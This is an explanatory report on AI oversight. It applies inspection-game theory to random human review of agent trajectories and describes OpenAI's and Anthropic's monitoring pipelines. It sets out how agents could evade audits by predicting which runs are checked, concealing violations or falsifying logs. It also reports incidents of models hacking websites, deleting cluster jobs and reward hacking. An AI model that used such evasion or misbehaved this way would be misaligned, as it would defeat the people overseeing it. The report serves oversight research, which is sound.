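No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee violates, which makes inspecting worthwhile. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, which makes inspecting a waste. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

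If the inspector inspects with probability p, the inspectee gains 1 − 5p on average from a violation, which is zero when p is 20%. If the inspectee violates with probability q, the inspector loses 10q on average by not inspecting, which equals the loss from an inspection when q is 10%. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore inspects 20% of the time and the inspectee violates 10% of the time.

Doubling the penalty to 10 lowers the inspection rate to 10% but leaves the violation rate, q, at 10%, because q depends only on the inspector's costs.

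The inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate beforehand and keeping to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. At a rate of 21%, the inspectee would get −0.05 on average from a violation, and so complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21. But the inspector must then keep inspecting someone who never violates, and will be strongly tempted to stop. An organisation that drops its random reviews whenever it finds no violations hasn't made this commitment.

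### Predictable inspections

An inspector who leads announces the inspection rate but not which tasks will be checked. Suppose the same inspectee performs ten tasks and the inspector checks two of them. If the inspector always checks the fifth and the tenth, the inspectee can violate in the other eight and gain 8 units without any penalty. If the inspector picks two at random, each task has a 20% chance of inspection, and the inspectee gains nothing on average from a violation. The predictable rule also makes the results misleading, because the two inspected tasks are clean even when the inspectee violates in all the others.

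Melvin Dresher analysed a harder version, in which an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods and the inspectee can count them. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general form of it. Take three periods and one visit, with a successful violation worth 1 to the inspectee and a caught one costing 1. His formulas tell the inspector to:

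- visit in the first period with a probability of 1/4
- if the visit is still unused, visit in the second period with a probability of 1/3
- if it is still unused after that, visit in the third period

Over the whole game, the chances of a visit in the three periods are 25%, 25% and 50%. The inspectee gains 0.5 on average. If the inspector always came in the first period, the inspectee would wait and gain 1.

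Even under the best random schedule, the inspectee can gain by waiting until it has seen the visit and then violating safely. An organisation that reviews finished tasks can avoid this weakness by waiting until the week has ended and drawing its reviews from the whole week's work. If it drew all 90 random reviews from Monday's trajectories, work from Tuesday onwards would have no chance of random review.

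Reviewing only the highest-scoring trajectories is also predictable in this sense. Low-scoring trajectories are never reviewed, so the rule can't deter misbehaviour that an agent expects to score low.

### How large must the penalty be?

A violation doesn't pay, on average, if:

inspection probability × chance of recognition × penalty ≥ gain

The chance of recognition is the reviewer accuracy from earlier sections. With 90 random reviews among 99,590 unflagged trajectories, the inspection probability is 0.09%. The penalty must then be about 1,100 times the gain even if reviewers are perfect, and about 1,400 times the gain if they recognise 80% of bad trajectories.

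The monitor changes this calculation a great deal. An agent that can't predict its score faces the monitor's detection rate as well as the random draw. For perfect reviewers, the invented organisation's arrangements compare as follows:

| Misbehaviour | Chance of review | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case, strict threshold, all flags read | 60% | 1.7 × gain |
| Typical case, loose threshold, 500 of 1,079 flags read at random | 37% | 2.7 × gain |
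| Unflagged case in the highest-risk class, 10 reviews among 2,000 | 0.5% | 200 × gain |
| Unflagged case, 90 random reviews among 99,590 | 0.09% | 1,100 × gain |

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as wasting time, because they take reviews away from correct flags. Randomly reviewing unflagged trajectories adds almost nothing to the deterrence of typical misbehaviour. It matters only for violations that the agent expects the monitor to miss, and it deters those only if the penalty is very large. Even if the penalty were ten times the agent's gain, the organisation would have to review about 10,000 unflagged trajectories a week to deter them, which is 20 times its whole budget.

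The result looks different for a model that violates repeatedly. Over 1,000 separate unflagged violations, the chance that reviewers open at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 60%

If one discovery led to a penalty for the whole series, that penalty would need to be only about 1.7 times the total gain. This assumes that the discovery comes after all 1,000 violations and that the penalty falls on whatever made the choices. Both assumptions are doubtful when each violation happens in a separate run of the model.

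### Many violators and one budget

A violation's chance of inspection can also depend on how many other violations go to the same reviewers. If a change to the invented organisation's agents raised the number of bad trajectories from 100 to 1,000 a week, the strict threshold would produce about 947 flags. If reviewers opened 500 of them at random, each violation's chance of inspection would fall from 60% to 32%.

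If the penalty is twice the gain, an agent loses on average by violating when few agents do it, but gains on average when 1,000 trajectories a week are bad. The same rule and budget can therefore sustain either widespread compliance or widespread violation.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, presents a general model in which one party commits to an audit policy and many agents respond to it. The model makes the cautious assumption that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for that party. The paper gives efficient algorithms for finding the best policy, both when the policy can respond to the overall pattern of reports and when it can't, and extends the results to limited audit budgets. These agents are people or firms that may misreport private information to get benefits or credit, not AI systems. The mathematics could apply to AI agents only if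 they also weigh gains against penalties.

In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator and the firms it supervises, and find that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce similar congestion instead of deterrence. When reviewers have too little time to check the flagged violations, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

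### Concealment and records

So far the only choice has been whether to violate, but a violator may also be able to hide the evidence. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this in a 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* According to Market Business News, a provider in their model sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect. The agent can take an authorised or unauthorised path, and it can spend effort making an unauthorised action harder to detect.

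In this model, more inspection deters some violations but gives the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide theirs. In an invented example, the penalty is 50 units and reviewers recognise 80% of the open violations they inspect. Hiding a violation takes the agent 1 unit of effort and lowers that share to 20%. There are 1,000 opportunities to gain 1 unit from a violation and another 1,000 to gain 3 units.

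At an inspection rate of 2%, an open violation has an expected penalty of 0.8. Hiding it would cut the penalty to 0.2, but the effort would outweigh that reduction, so the agents commit all 2,000 violations openly. At a rate of 10%, the expected penalty for an open violation is 4. Hiding lowers the combined burden of penalty and effort to 2, so only the 1,000 larger violations are still worthwhile, and the agents hide all of them.

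| | 2% inspected | 10% inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2,000, all open | 1,000, all hidden |
| Violations recognised | 32 | 20 |
| Estimate from the inspected sample | 1,600 | 200 |

The estimate divides the number of recognised violations by the inspection rate. More inspection halves the actual number of violations, but the estimate falls by almost 90%, so an organisation that ignored concealment would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

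As Market Business News reports, Gans and Holden find that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions:

- evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it
- the agent doesn't learn which actions will be audited before it acts
- the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective

In the invented example, reviewers still recognise 20% of hidden violations, so raising the penalty to 500 would deter all the violations at an inspection rate of only 2%. If hiding removed all the evidence for the same 1 unit of effort, reviewers would recognise no hidden violations, and the larger violations would still earn 2 units whatever the penalty or the inspection rate.

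Much therefore depends on who can write to the record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists the integrity of the supporting record as one of five conditions for a defensible audit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, by default, the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. The paper assumes that an agent may leave out an action but never records one it didn't take. Under that assumption, a log can prove that the agent broke a rule but not that it complied.

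In the case of the deleted branches, a shared server that kept its own list of deletions would give reviewers a second record to compare with the first, provided the agent had no permission to change the server's list. The concern about tampering has some basis in practice. According to Digi24's *Raport alarmant*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, without success, to delete or falsify their activity history in internal tests.

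### Keeping the draw secret

An agent that knows which trajectories people will review can behave well in those and badly in the rest. That removes the deterrent, and it also ruins the random sample as a measurement. Zhu and colleagues derive the size of the error. If an organisation audits a random share of an agent's runs, the audited runs show only how often the agent violates when audited. The true rate is a weighted average over audited and unaudited runs, so the estimate is too low by:

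(1 − audit rate) × (violation rate when unaudited − violation rate when audited)

In a simulated extreme case, the auditor checks 20% of runs, and a scripted agent that knows which runs will be checked attempts violations only in the rest. The agent attempts a violation in 79.2% of 500 runs, but the estimated violation rate is 0%, with an upper 95% limit of about 6%.

Auditing more runs doesn't solve the problem unless the organisation audits nearly all of them. A larger sample reduces the error slightly, but it narrows the confidence interval faster, so the interval excludes the true rate sooner. In an analysis based on real runs, the interval's upper limit fell below the true rate after about 4,900 runs at a 5% audit rate, but after about 1,600 at 20%.

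The safest remedy is to wait until the agent has acted before choosing what to review, because the choice then can't affect the agent's actions. The invented organisation can do this easily because it reviews tasks only after they end. Some checks have to come earlier, such as approval for an irreversible action. In those cases, the organisation must keep the random choice from affecting anything the agent sees before it acts.

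The organisation can disclose the audit rate. Zhu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rule and every probability, and prove that the estimate is still right on average if the draw stays secret. Deterrence requires the agent to have some idea of the rate, because an unknown risk can't influence its choice. A manager could therefore tell agents that people review one trajectory in a thousand, as long as nothing reveals which one.

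### What counts as a penalty for a model?

The theory so far assumes that the inspectee cares about the penalty. A person can lose money or a job, but an AI agent has no savings, and its run may have ended days before a reviewer reads the trajectory.

A developer can penalise a model during training by giving a bad trajectory a lower reward, which makes similar behaviour less likely later. This works even if the model doesn't anticipate inspections. The deterrence condition still describes the average reward, because training favours violations if they earn more on average than compliance. But a model in training learns from the penalties it receives, not from a known probability of inspection. At an inspection rate of 0.09%, a model that commits 1,000 violations has a 40% chance of receiving no penalty. Training software also often caps or rescales rewards, so a penalty of 1,100 times the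 gain might not be applied in full.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives a model in which the probability of detection rises with the reward that an agent takes by cheating. The agent chooses the reward r that maximises:

r − λ × probability of detection at r

Here λ measures how heavily detection counts against the agent. The agent cheats only if the best value it can reach by cheating exceeds the reward for honest work. Under the paper's assumptions, a higher λ never increases the reward the agent takes by cheating and usually reduces it. The same analysis shows that an audit that reruns the agent's program on new data raises the chance of detection only for shortcuts whose advantage disappears on that data, so it doesn't deter the others, no matter how often people run it.

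Consequences can deter an agent during a task only if it knows about them while working. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes software that adds a short statement of the agent's pay and authority to its context. The software audits some results at random, pays a bonus that can depend on the audit, and raises or lowers the agent's authority after each cycle of tasks. The paper treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audits for an agent that games the system. This follows from the logic of inspection games, but experiments would have to show whether a bonus mentioned in the context changes a model's behavior.

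Rewarding an agent for stopping may be easier than threatening it. Market Business News describes an example from Gans and Holden in which an agent is given an unsolvable task and gets credit only for completing it. If success earns 1, while stopping and getting caught both earn 0, an unauthorised attempt has a higher expected reward than stopping unless reviewers catch every attempt. If an honest report that the task can't be done earned 0.5, the attempt would be the better choice only when its chance of escaping review was above 50%. At the strict threshold, that chance is 40% for a typical violation, so the agent would do better to stop. For a violation that the agent knows the monitor will miss, the chance would be about 99.9%, so stopping would have to earn nearly as much as success to be the better choice.

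*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that hiding whether a task is a test can both reveal misaligned AI systems and discipline their behaviour.

Inspection games may describe the people who run agents better than the agents themselves. A team that could lose its agents' access to payments has a reason to set up those agents carefully, and the team will remember the last review.

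### Do agents respond to expected inspection?

The results about equilibrium, concealment and secrecy are theorems, but the evidence that real agents satisfy the theorems' assumptions is much weaker.

Agents respond to some costs within a task. Soltes and Jung had 20 commercial AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, as described in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). They charged the agents $2 a day and a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. The agents economised, and in their reasoning logs they weighed refund decisions less carefully. But these charges were certain and immediate, whereas an inspection is uncertain and may come after the task ends.

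*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* has more directly relevant data, but they are hard to interpret. Average efficacy scores fell from 8.24 to 6.15 over successive rounds, which is the direction the paper's model predicts. However, the pool of survivors also changed between rounds, so the fall doesn't directly measure a response to stronger detection.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a visible audit notice changes what an agent does. They used 136 cases in which GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, had already followed a harmful instruction hidden in material it read. In one condition, that instruction also told the agent to hold back if it saw an audit notice. The agent carried out the harmful action in 67.6% of cases without a notice and 54.4% with one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

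Another condition kept the notice but left out the instruction to hold back, so any change would have been the agent's own response. The rate fell from 83.1% to 75.7%, but after correction for the number of comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow an explicit rule about audits, but not that it avoids audits unprompted.

More capable models may pay closer attention to checks and may also be wrong about them. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* summarises METR's finding that OpenAI's agents acted on a mistaken belief about what an automated scorer would examine. If inspection deters an agent at all, the agent is responding to the inspection it expects, which may differ from the one the organisation carries out.

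An organisation could test for deterrence by telling a random half of its agents that people may review their work and comparing the two groups. In the invented organisation, where the base rate is 0.1%, the test would need about 47,000 fully reviewed trajectories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that misbehaviour had halved. That is more than three and a half years of the review budget. A practical test would have to use tasks on which misbehaviour is common, as Kezendirane did, and agents might respond differently in ordinary work.

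## How do AI developers divide human review today?

As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about how they monitor their own agents' finished work. Both use automated monitors to select what people review. Their accounts leave out many of the numbers needed to fully reconstruct a week of monitoring, from the first trajectory to the last verdict.

### OpenAI's pipeline

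Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that review follows about 30 minutes later. When OpenAI described the system in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. It read the agent's reasoning and everything the agent had seen and done, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases to people. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups.

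According to secondhand figures, OpenAI's traffic came to tens of millions of trajectories, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. If these figures are right, at most about 1 trajectory in 10,000 led to a moderate alert. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 trajectories would take 250 hours, so OpenAI may not have needed to ration those reviews.

At the invented organisation's base rate of 0.1%, ten million trajectories would contain 10,000 bad ones, ten times OpenAI's number of alerts. Serious misbehaviour may be very rare in OpenAI's internal work, or the threshold for a moderate alert may be strict. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many alerts the reviewers confirmed, how many less severe alerts there were, and whether anyone read those.

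In a September case that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a person began the review within about 18 minutes. This is the clearest sign of how the system has worked since the incidents of summer 2026. The review began sooner than the 30 minutes in the earlier account, but a serious case would probably get attention sooner than most. The case doesn't show that OpenAI now reviews more alerts or chooses them differently.

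### Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitoring pipeline that produced far more flags than people could read. For more than 90% of employees, a model checked at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands that Claude Code produced. The other employees had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed more privacy.

The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the remaining flags. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. Several flags can come from one transcript, so the researcher may have read more than one in 500 of the flagged transcripts.

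The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial sabotage attempts in Anthropic's largest test and about 98% or more in three smaller ones. Anthropic didn't test the filter applied after the monitor, so these results don't show how many attempts would have reached the researcher.

The report also admits that approval fatigue affects Anthropic's own staff, who review Claude Code's commands poorly and mostly approve its code changes automatically.

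### Sampling by type of traffic

Anthropic later moved to two monitors that sample different kinds of internal traffic at different rates. A security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
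| Tool calls that could have an impact, from the most common coding agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Anthropic gave the same rates in an earlier risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything the output-only monitor flags. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, the company excludes some non-coding work from this monitoring, although it logs most of that work.

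A long task is more likely to be sampled than a short one because it contains more calls. If the company samples each call independently at 25%, a task with ten such calls has about a 94% chance that the monitor reads at least one of them. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is about 2%.

The position of a harmful call also matters, because the monitor receives only the record up to the call it samples. In a run of ten calls, sampling any of them can expose a harmful first call, but the monitor has only a 25% chance of checking a harmful last call.

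According to the blog, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. These incidents suggest that the company had misclassified some high-risk work, though a low sampling rate may be reasonable for low-risk work.

### From flags to people

In the Mythos Preview report, the output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, and the other monitor flagged 1%. That second monitor had flagged 0.3% until Anthropic had it reason before answering. The change improved detection in most tests. In one, the monitor caught 93% of 69 harmful attempts, up from 70%. The change also seems to have tripled the share of traffic flagged, although the traffic itself had changed in the meantime.

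A filter then removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. Researchers received about 30 summaries a week and read on the order of 50 trajectories. At 15 minutes each, reading 50 trajectories would take 12.5 hours, less than a third of a full-time week.

The August report still gives a figure of about 50 trajectories read by people. According to thezvi, the report's filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true positives. If the monitors still raised 10,000 false alarms a week, about 54 would get through, close to the number that people read. This may be a coincidence, because the current number of flags isn't given. But with so few reviews available, a filter has to be very strict to avoid a queue, which makes it likely to discard real cases.

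To test the filter for the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic staff planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, and the filter passed four. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's pass rate runs from 28% to 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly updates the filter without checking how many true cases the new version misses.

Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster on two occasions. The monitor flagged both incidents, but this stage of the pipeline didn't pass them on to a researcher, probably because the filter concentrated on a list of severe risks. Anthropic says it would like the pipeline to surface such cases.

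The August report describes another unmonitored deletion. According to the blog, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic didn't log this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff discovered the problem from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

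Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. If researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week, the filter will have to discard an even larger share of the flags.

### The missing numbers

The next table compares the pipelines. A question mark means a number is missing from these accounts, and the OpenAI traffic and flag figures are the secondhand ones.

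| Stage | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview report | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total traffic | Tens of millions of trajectories | ? | ? | ? |
| Share monitored | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of staff | From all to 0.02%, by type | From all to 0.02%, by type |
| Flags | About 1,000 moderate, none at the highest level, lower levels ? | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of monitored traffic, total ? | ? |
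| Flags after filtering | ? | ? | 5% for one monitor, ? for the other | False alarms cut about 185-fold, total ? |
| Human reviews | ? | Summaries and about 20 transcripts a week | About 30 summaries and 50 trajectories a week | About 50 trajectories a week |
| Confirmed cases | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Both companies describe some of what they found. In February, for instance, Anthropic reported that neither monitors nor employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to one of its main sabotage risks. None of the accounts gives the number of reviews that ended in a confirmed case, so outsiders cannot calculate precision or judge what reviewers would find with another 50 reviews a week.

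Even a count of zero flags can be misleading. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological misuse didn't run on traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off flag logging, so about 133 million exchanges produced nothing for anyone to review. A single planted test case could have revealed the fault. These were chats rather than agent tasks, but the same fault could affect any monitor.

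Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. According to the blog, the search flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

### Does anyone read unflagged work at random?

Anthropic sends the traffic it samples to a monitor, and a person sees it only if the monitor flags it and the filter lets it through. The sampling rates therefore don't measure random review by people. If the monitor can't recognise a type of failure, raising the sampling rate from 0.02% to 100% won't help catch it.

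Sampling does allow Anthropic to estimate how many flags it would get from full coverage, but not how much the monitor misses.

Neither company has published an account of people regularly reading a random sample of unflagged agent work. Anthropic's February report mentions human audits of a small subset of Claude Code use, but it doesn't explain how the researcher chose the 20 transcripts each week. In the later reports, a summarising tool selects the most concerning actions for researchers to read.

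Anthropic used some random sampling to check the models that monitor its training and score its evaluations. For the Mythos Preview report, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's score. They didn't see many important problems that the models had missed.

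This helps rule out large, obvious failures in those scorers, but not rare ones. Suppose the researchers read 200 transcripts in 50 hours, including 50 chosen at random from those the scorers had passed. Even if all 50 were clean, up to 6% of the passed transcripts could still be bad.

thezvi argues that Anthropic should give every output some small chance of a check, however harmless it looks. He objects to leaving out steps in which the agent uses no tools, because a company should never create completely safe zones. He would also have the monitor flag anything it can't explain, since an odd case may reveal something interesting even when it isn't misbehaviour.

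Random review might have helped in an episode he describes. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review after the events at OpenAI.

If each incident occurred in one run, about 1 run in 47,000 contained an incident. Reviewers reading 50 random runs a week would have needed about 18 years on average to find the first. But the open internet connection was present in all 141,006 runs, and a reviewer might have noticed it in the first few runs they read if the record showed it.

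### GovAI's criticism and the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI concludes that the companies' published results don't let outsiders judge how well either company's monitoring works overall.

Its criticism of Anthropic is that a flag on a synthetic attack doesn't mean a person would see it, because later filters may discard the transcript. If a monitor flags 91% of attacks and a filter passes half of those, only about 46% reach a reviewer, but the published figure is still 91%.

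OpenAI says its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently reported. GovAI points out that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose the misbehaviour is obvious in 30 of 100 bad transcripts, employees report 20 of those, and the monitor flags all 30 but none of the other 70. The monitor then flags every transcript employees reported but detects only 30% of the bad ones.

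GovAI recommends that companies:

- report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- report the share of synthetic attacks that their pipeline sends to human review
- report the share of those that reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for

The first three recommendations would provide most of the values in the chain-of-stages formula. An outsider could estimate overall detection for attacks like those in the test from the share monitored, the share of attacks reaching a person and the share that reviewers escalate. The recommendations don't cover how many hours people spend reviewing or how they divide that time, so a company could follow all five without disclosing whether anyone reads unflagged work.

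Anthropic's reports now contain some of these figures. The February report gave no results for the filter, the gap GovAI criticises. The Mythos Preview report gave the four-out-of-five result, and the August report has further evidence on how many true cases the filter loses. But in the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't tested the whole pipeline on transcripts designed to defeat it.

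An OpenAI researcher who works on the company's monitoring has answered a similar objection to its tests. The researcher argued that a model would first have to work out how to evade the monitor, and that the monitor would probably detect this planning because current models' reasoning is easy to read. The researcher also called stress-testing the monitor a high priority. The argument is reasonable for deliberate evasion but weaker for ordinary mistakes, which an agent may make without any suspicious reasoning.

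### How review becomes thinner

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analyzed how oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, according to Help Net Security. They applied three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer, which they based on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In one change they describe, staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. This is an understandable response to alert fatigue, but it is risky when the behaviour is rare. A rule for behaviour that occurs about once every two years will have nothing to catch in about 61% of years, so an organisation that removed every rule without a catch in its first year would lose most of its rules against such behaviour.

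The number of code changes can also grow while the written review policy stays the same. Reviewers then have less time for each change, and nobody has to approve the reduction in scrutiny.

Agents also send reviewers explanations of the code they write. The researchers warn that people tend to accept the agent's account of what it meant to do, which makes their review less independent. Over time, reviewers also come to judge what is normal partly by agent-written code and tests, so an agent's consistent mistakes may start to look ordinary.

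Human code review at Anthropic may already have fallen. The February report says that people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases. thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most internal code reviews. If he is right, Anthropic has lost far more human review from this change than it gained by raising the number of trajectories read each week from 20 to 50. But the company may still have people check the most important changes.

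The Oxford and SaferAI analysis relies on public descriptions of how review is supposed to work, so it can't establish how much less thorough review has become at any company. The researchers propose that companies publish aggregated or redacted indicators and give the full data to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. An auditor with several months of data could check whether the time spent per review was falling.

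### The cost of a deep investigation

Weekly review budgets don't cover the cost of understanding a large incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, which pay for the use of AI models.

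They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Reading the transcripts alone would have taken 325 hours at 15 minutes each, or 1,950 hours at 90 minutes each, the time that the auditors had in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. Three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days.

Wijk and colleagues therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. The credits, which also paid for work on the messages and for experiments, come to roughly $300 per transcript. AI analysis on this scale is expensive, and people still have to check the results.

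At Anthropic's rate of about 50 trajectories a week, researchers would need 26 weeks to read 1,300. If a company relies on its ordinary reviewers to investigate incidents, routine review would therefore probably stop for a while after a serious one, unless the company can bring in other staff.

When Anthropic staff report strange behaviour on an internal messaging channel, the company decides how much effort to put into investigating it. It is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a major incident. It hasn't evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned behaviour and acknowledges that they may miss subtle cases.

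### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, and override or stop it.

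The article sets no minimum share of outputs or number of hours for human review, and no method for dividing reviews between flagged and unflagged activity. Its one numerical requirement is that at least two qualified people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. If the invented organisation had to apply a two-person rule to every flag, its 500 reviews would cover only 250 of the 410 weekly flags.

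These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An AI developer's internal coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

California's SB 53 is more directly relevant to the pipelines at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Help Net Security, it requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to file quarterly summaries. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no named person or team responsible for either task in the companies' public documents, though the companies may have assigned someone internally. The law lets companies decide how many trajectories people read and how to choose them.
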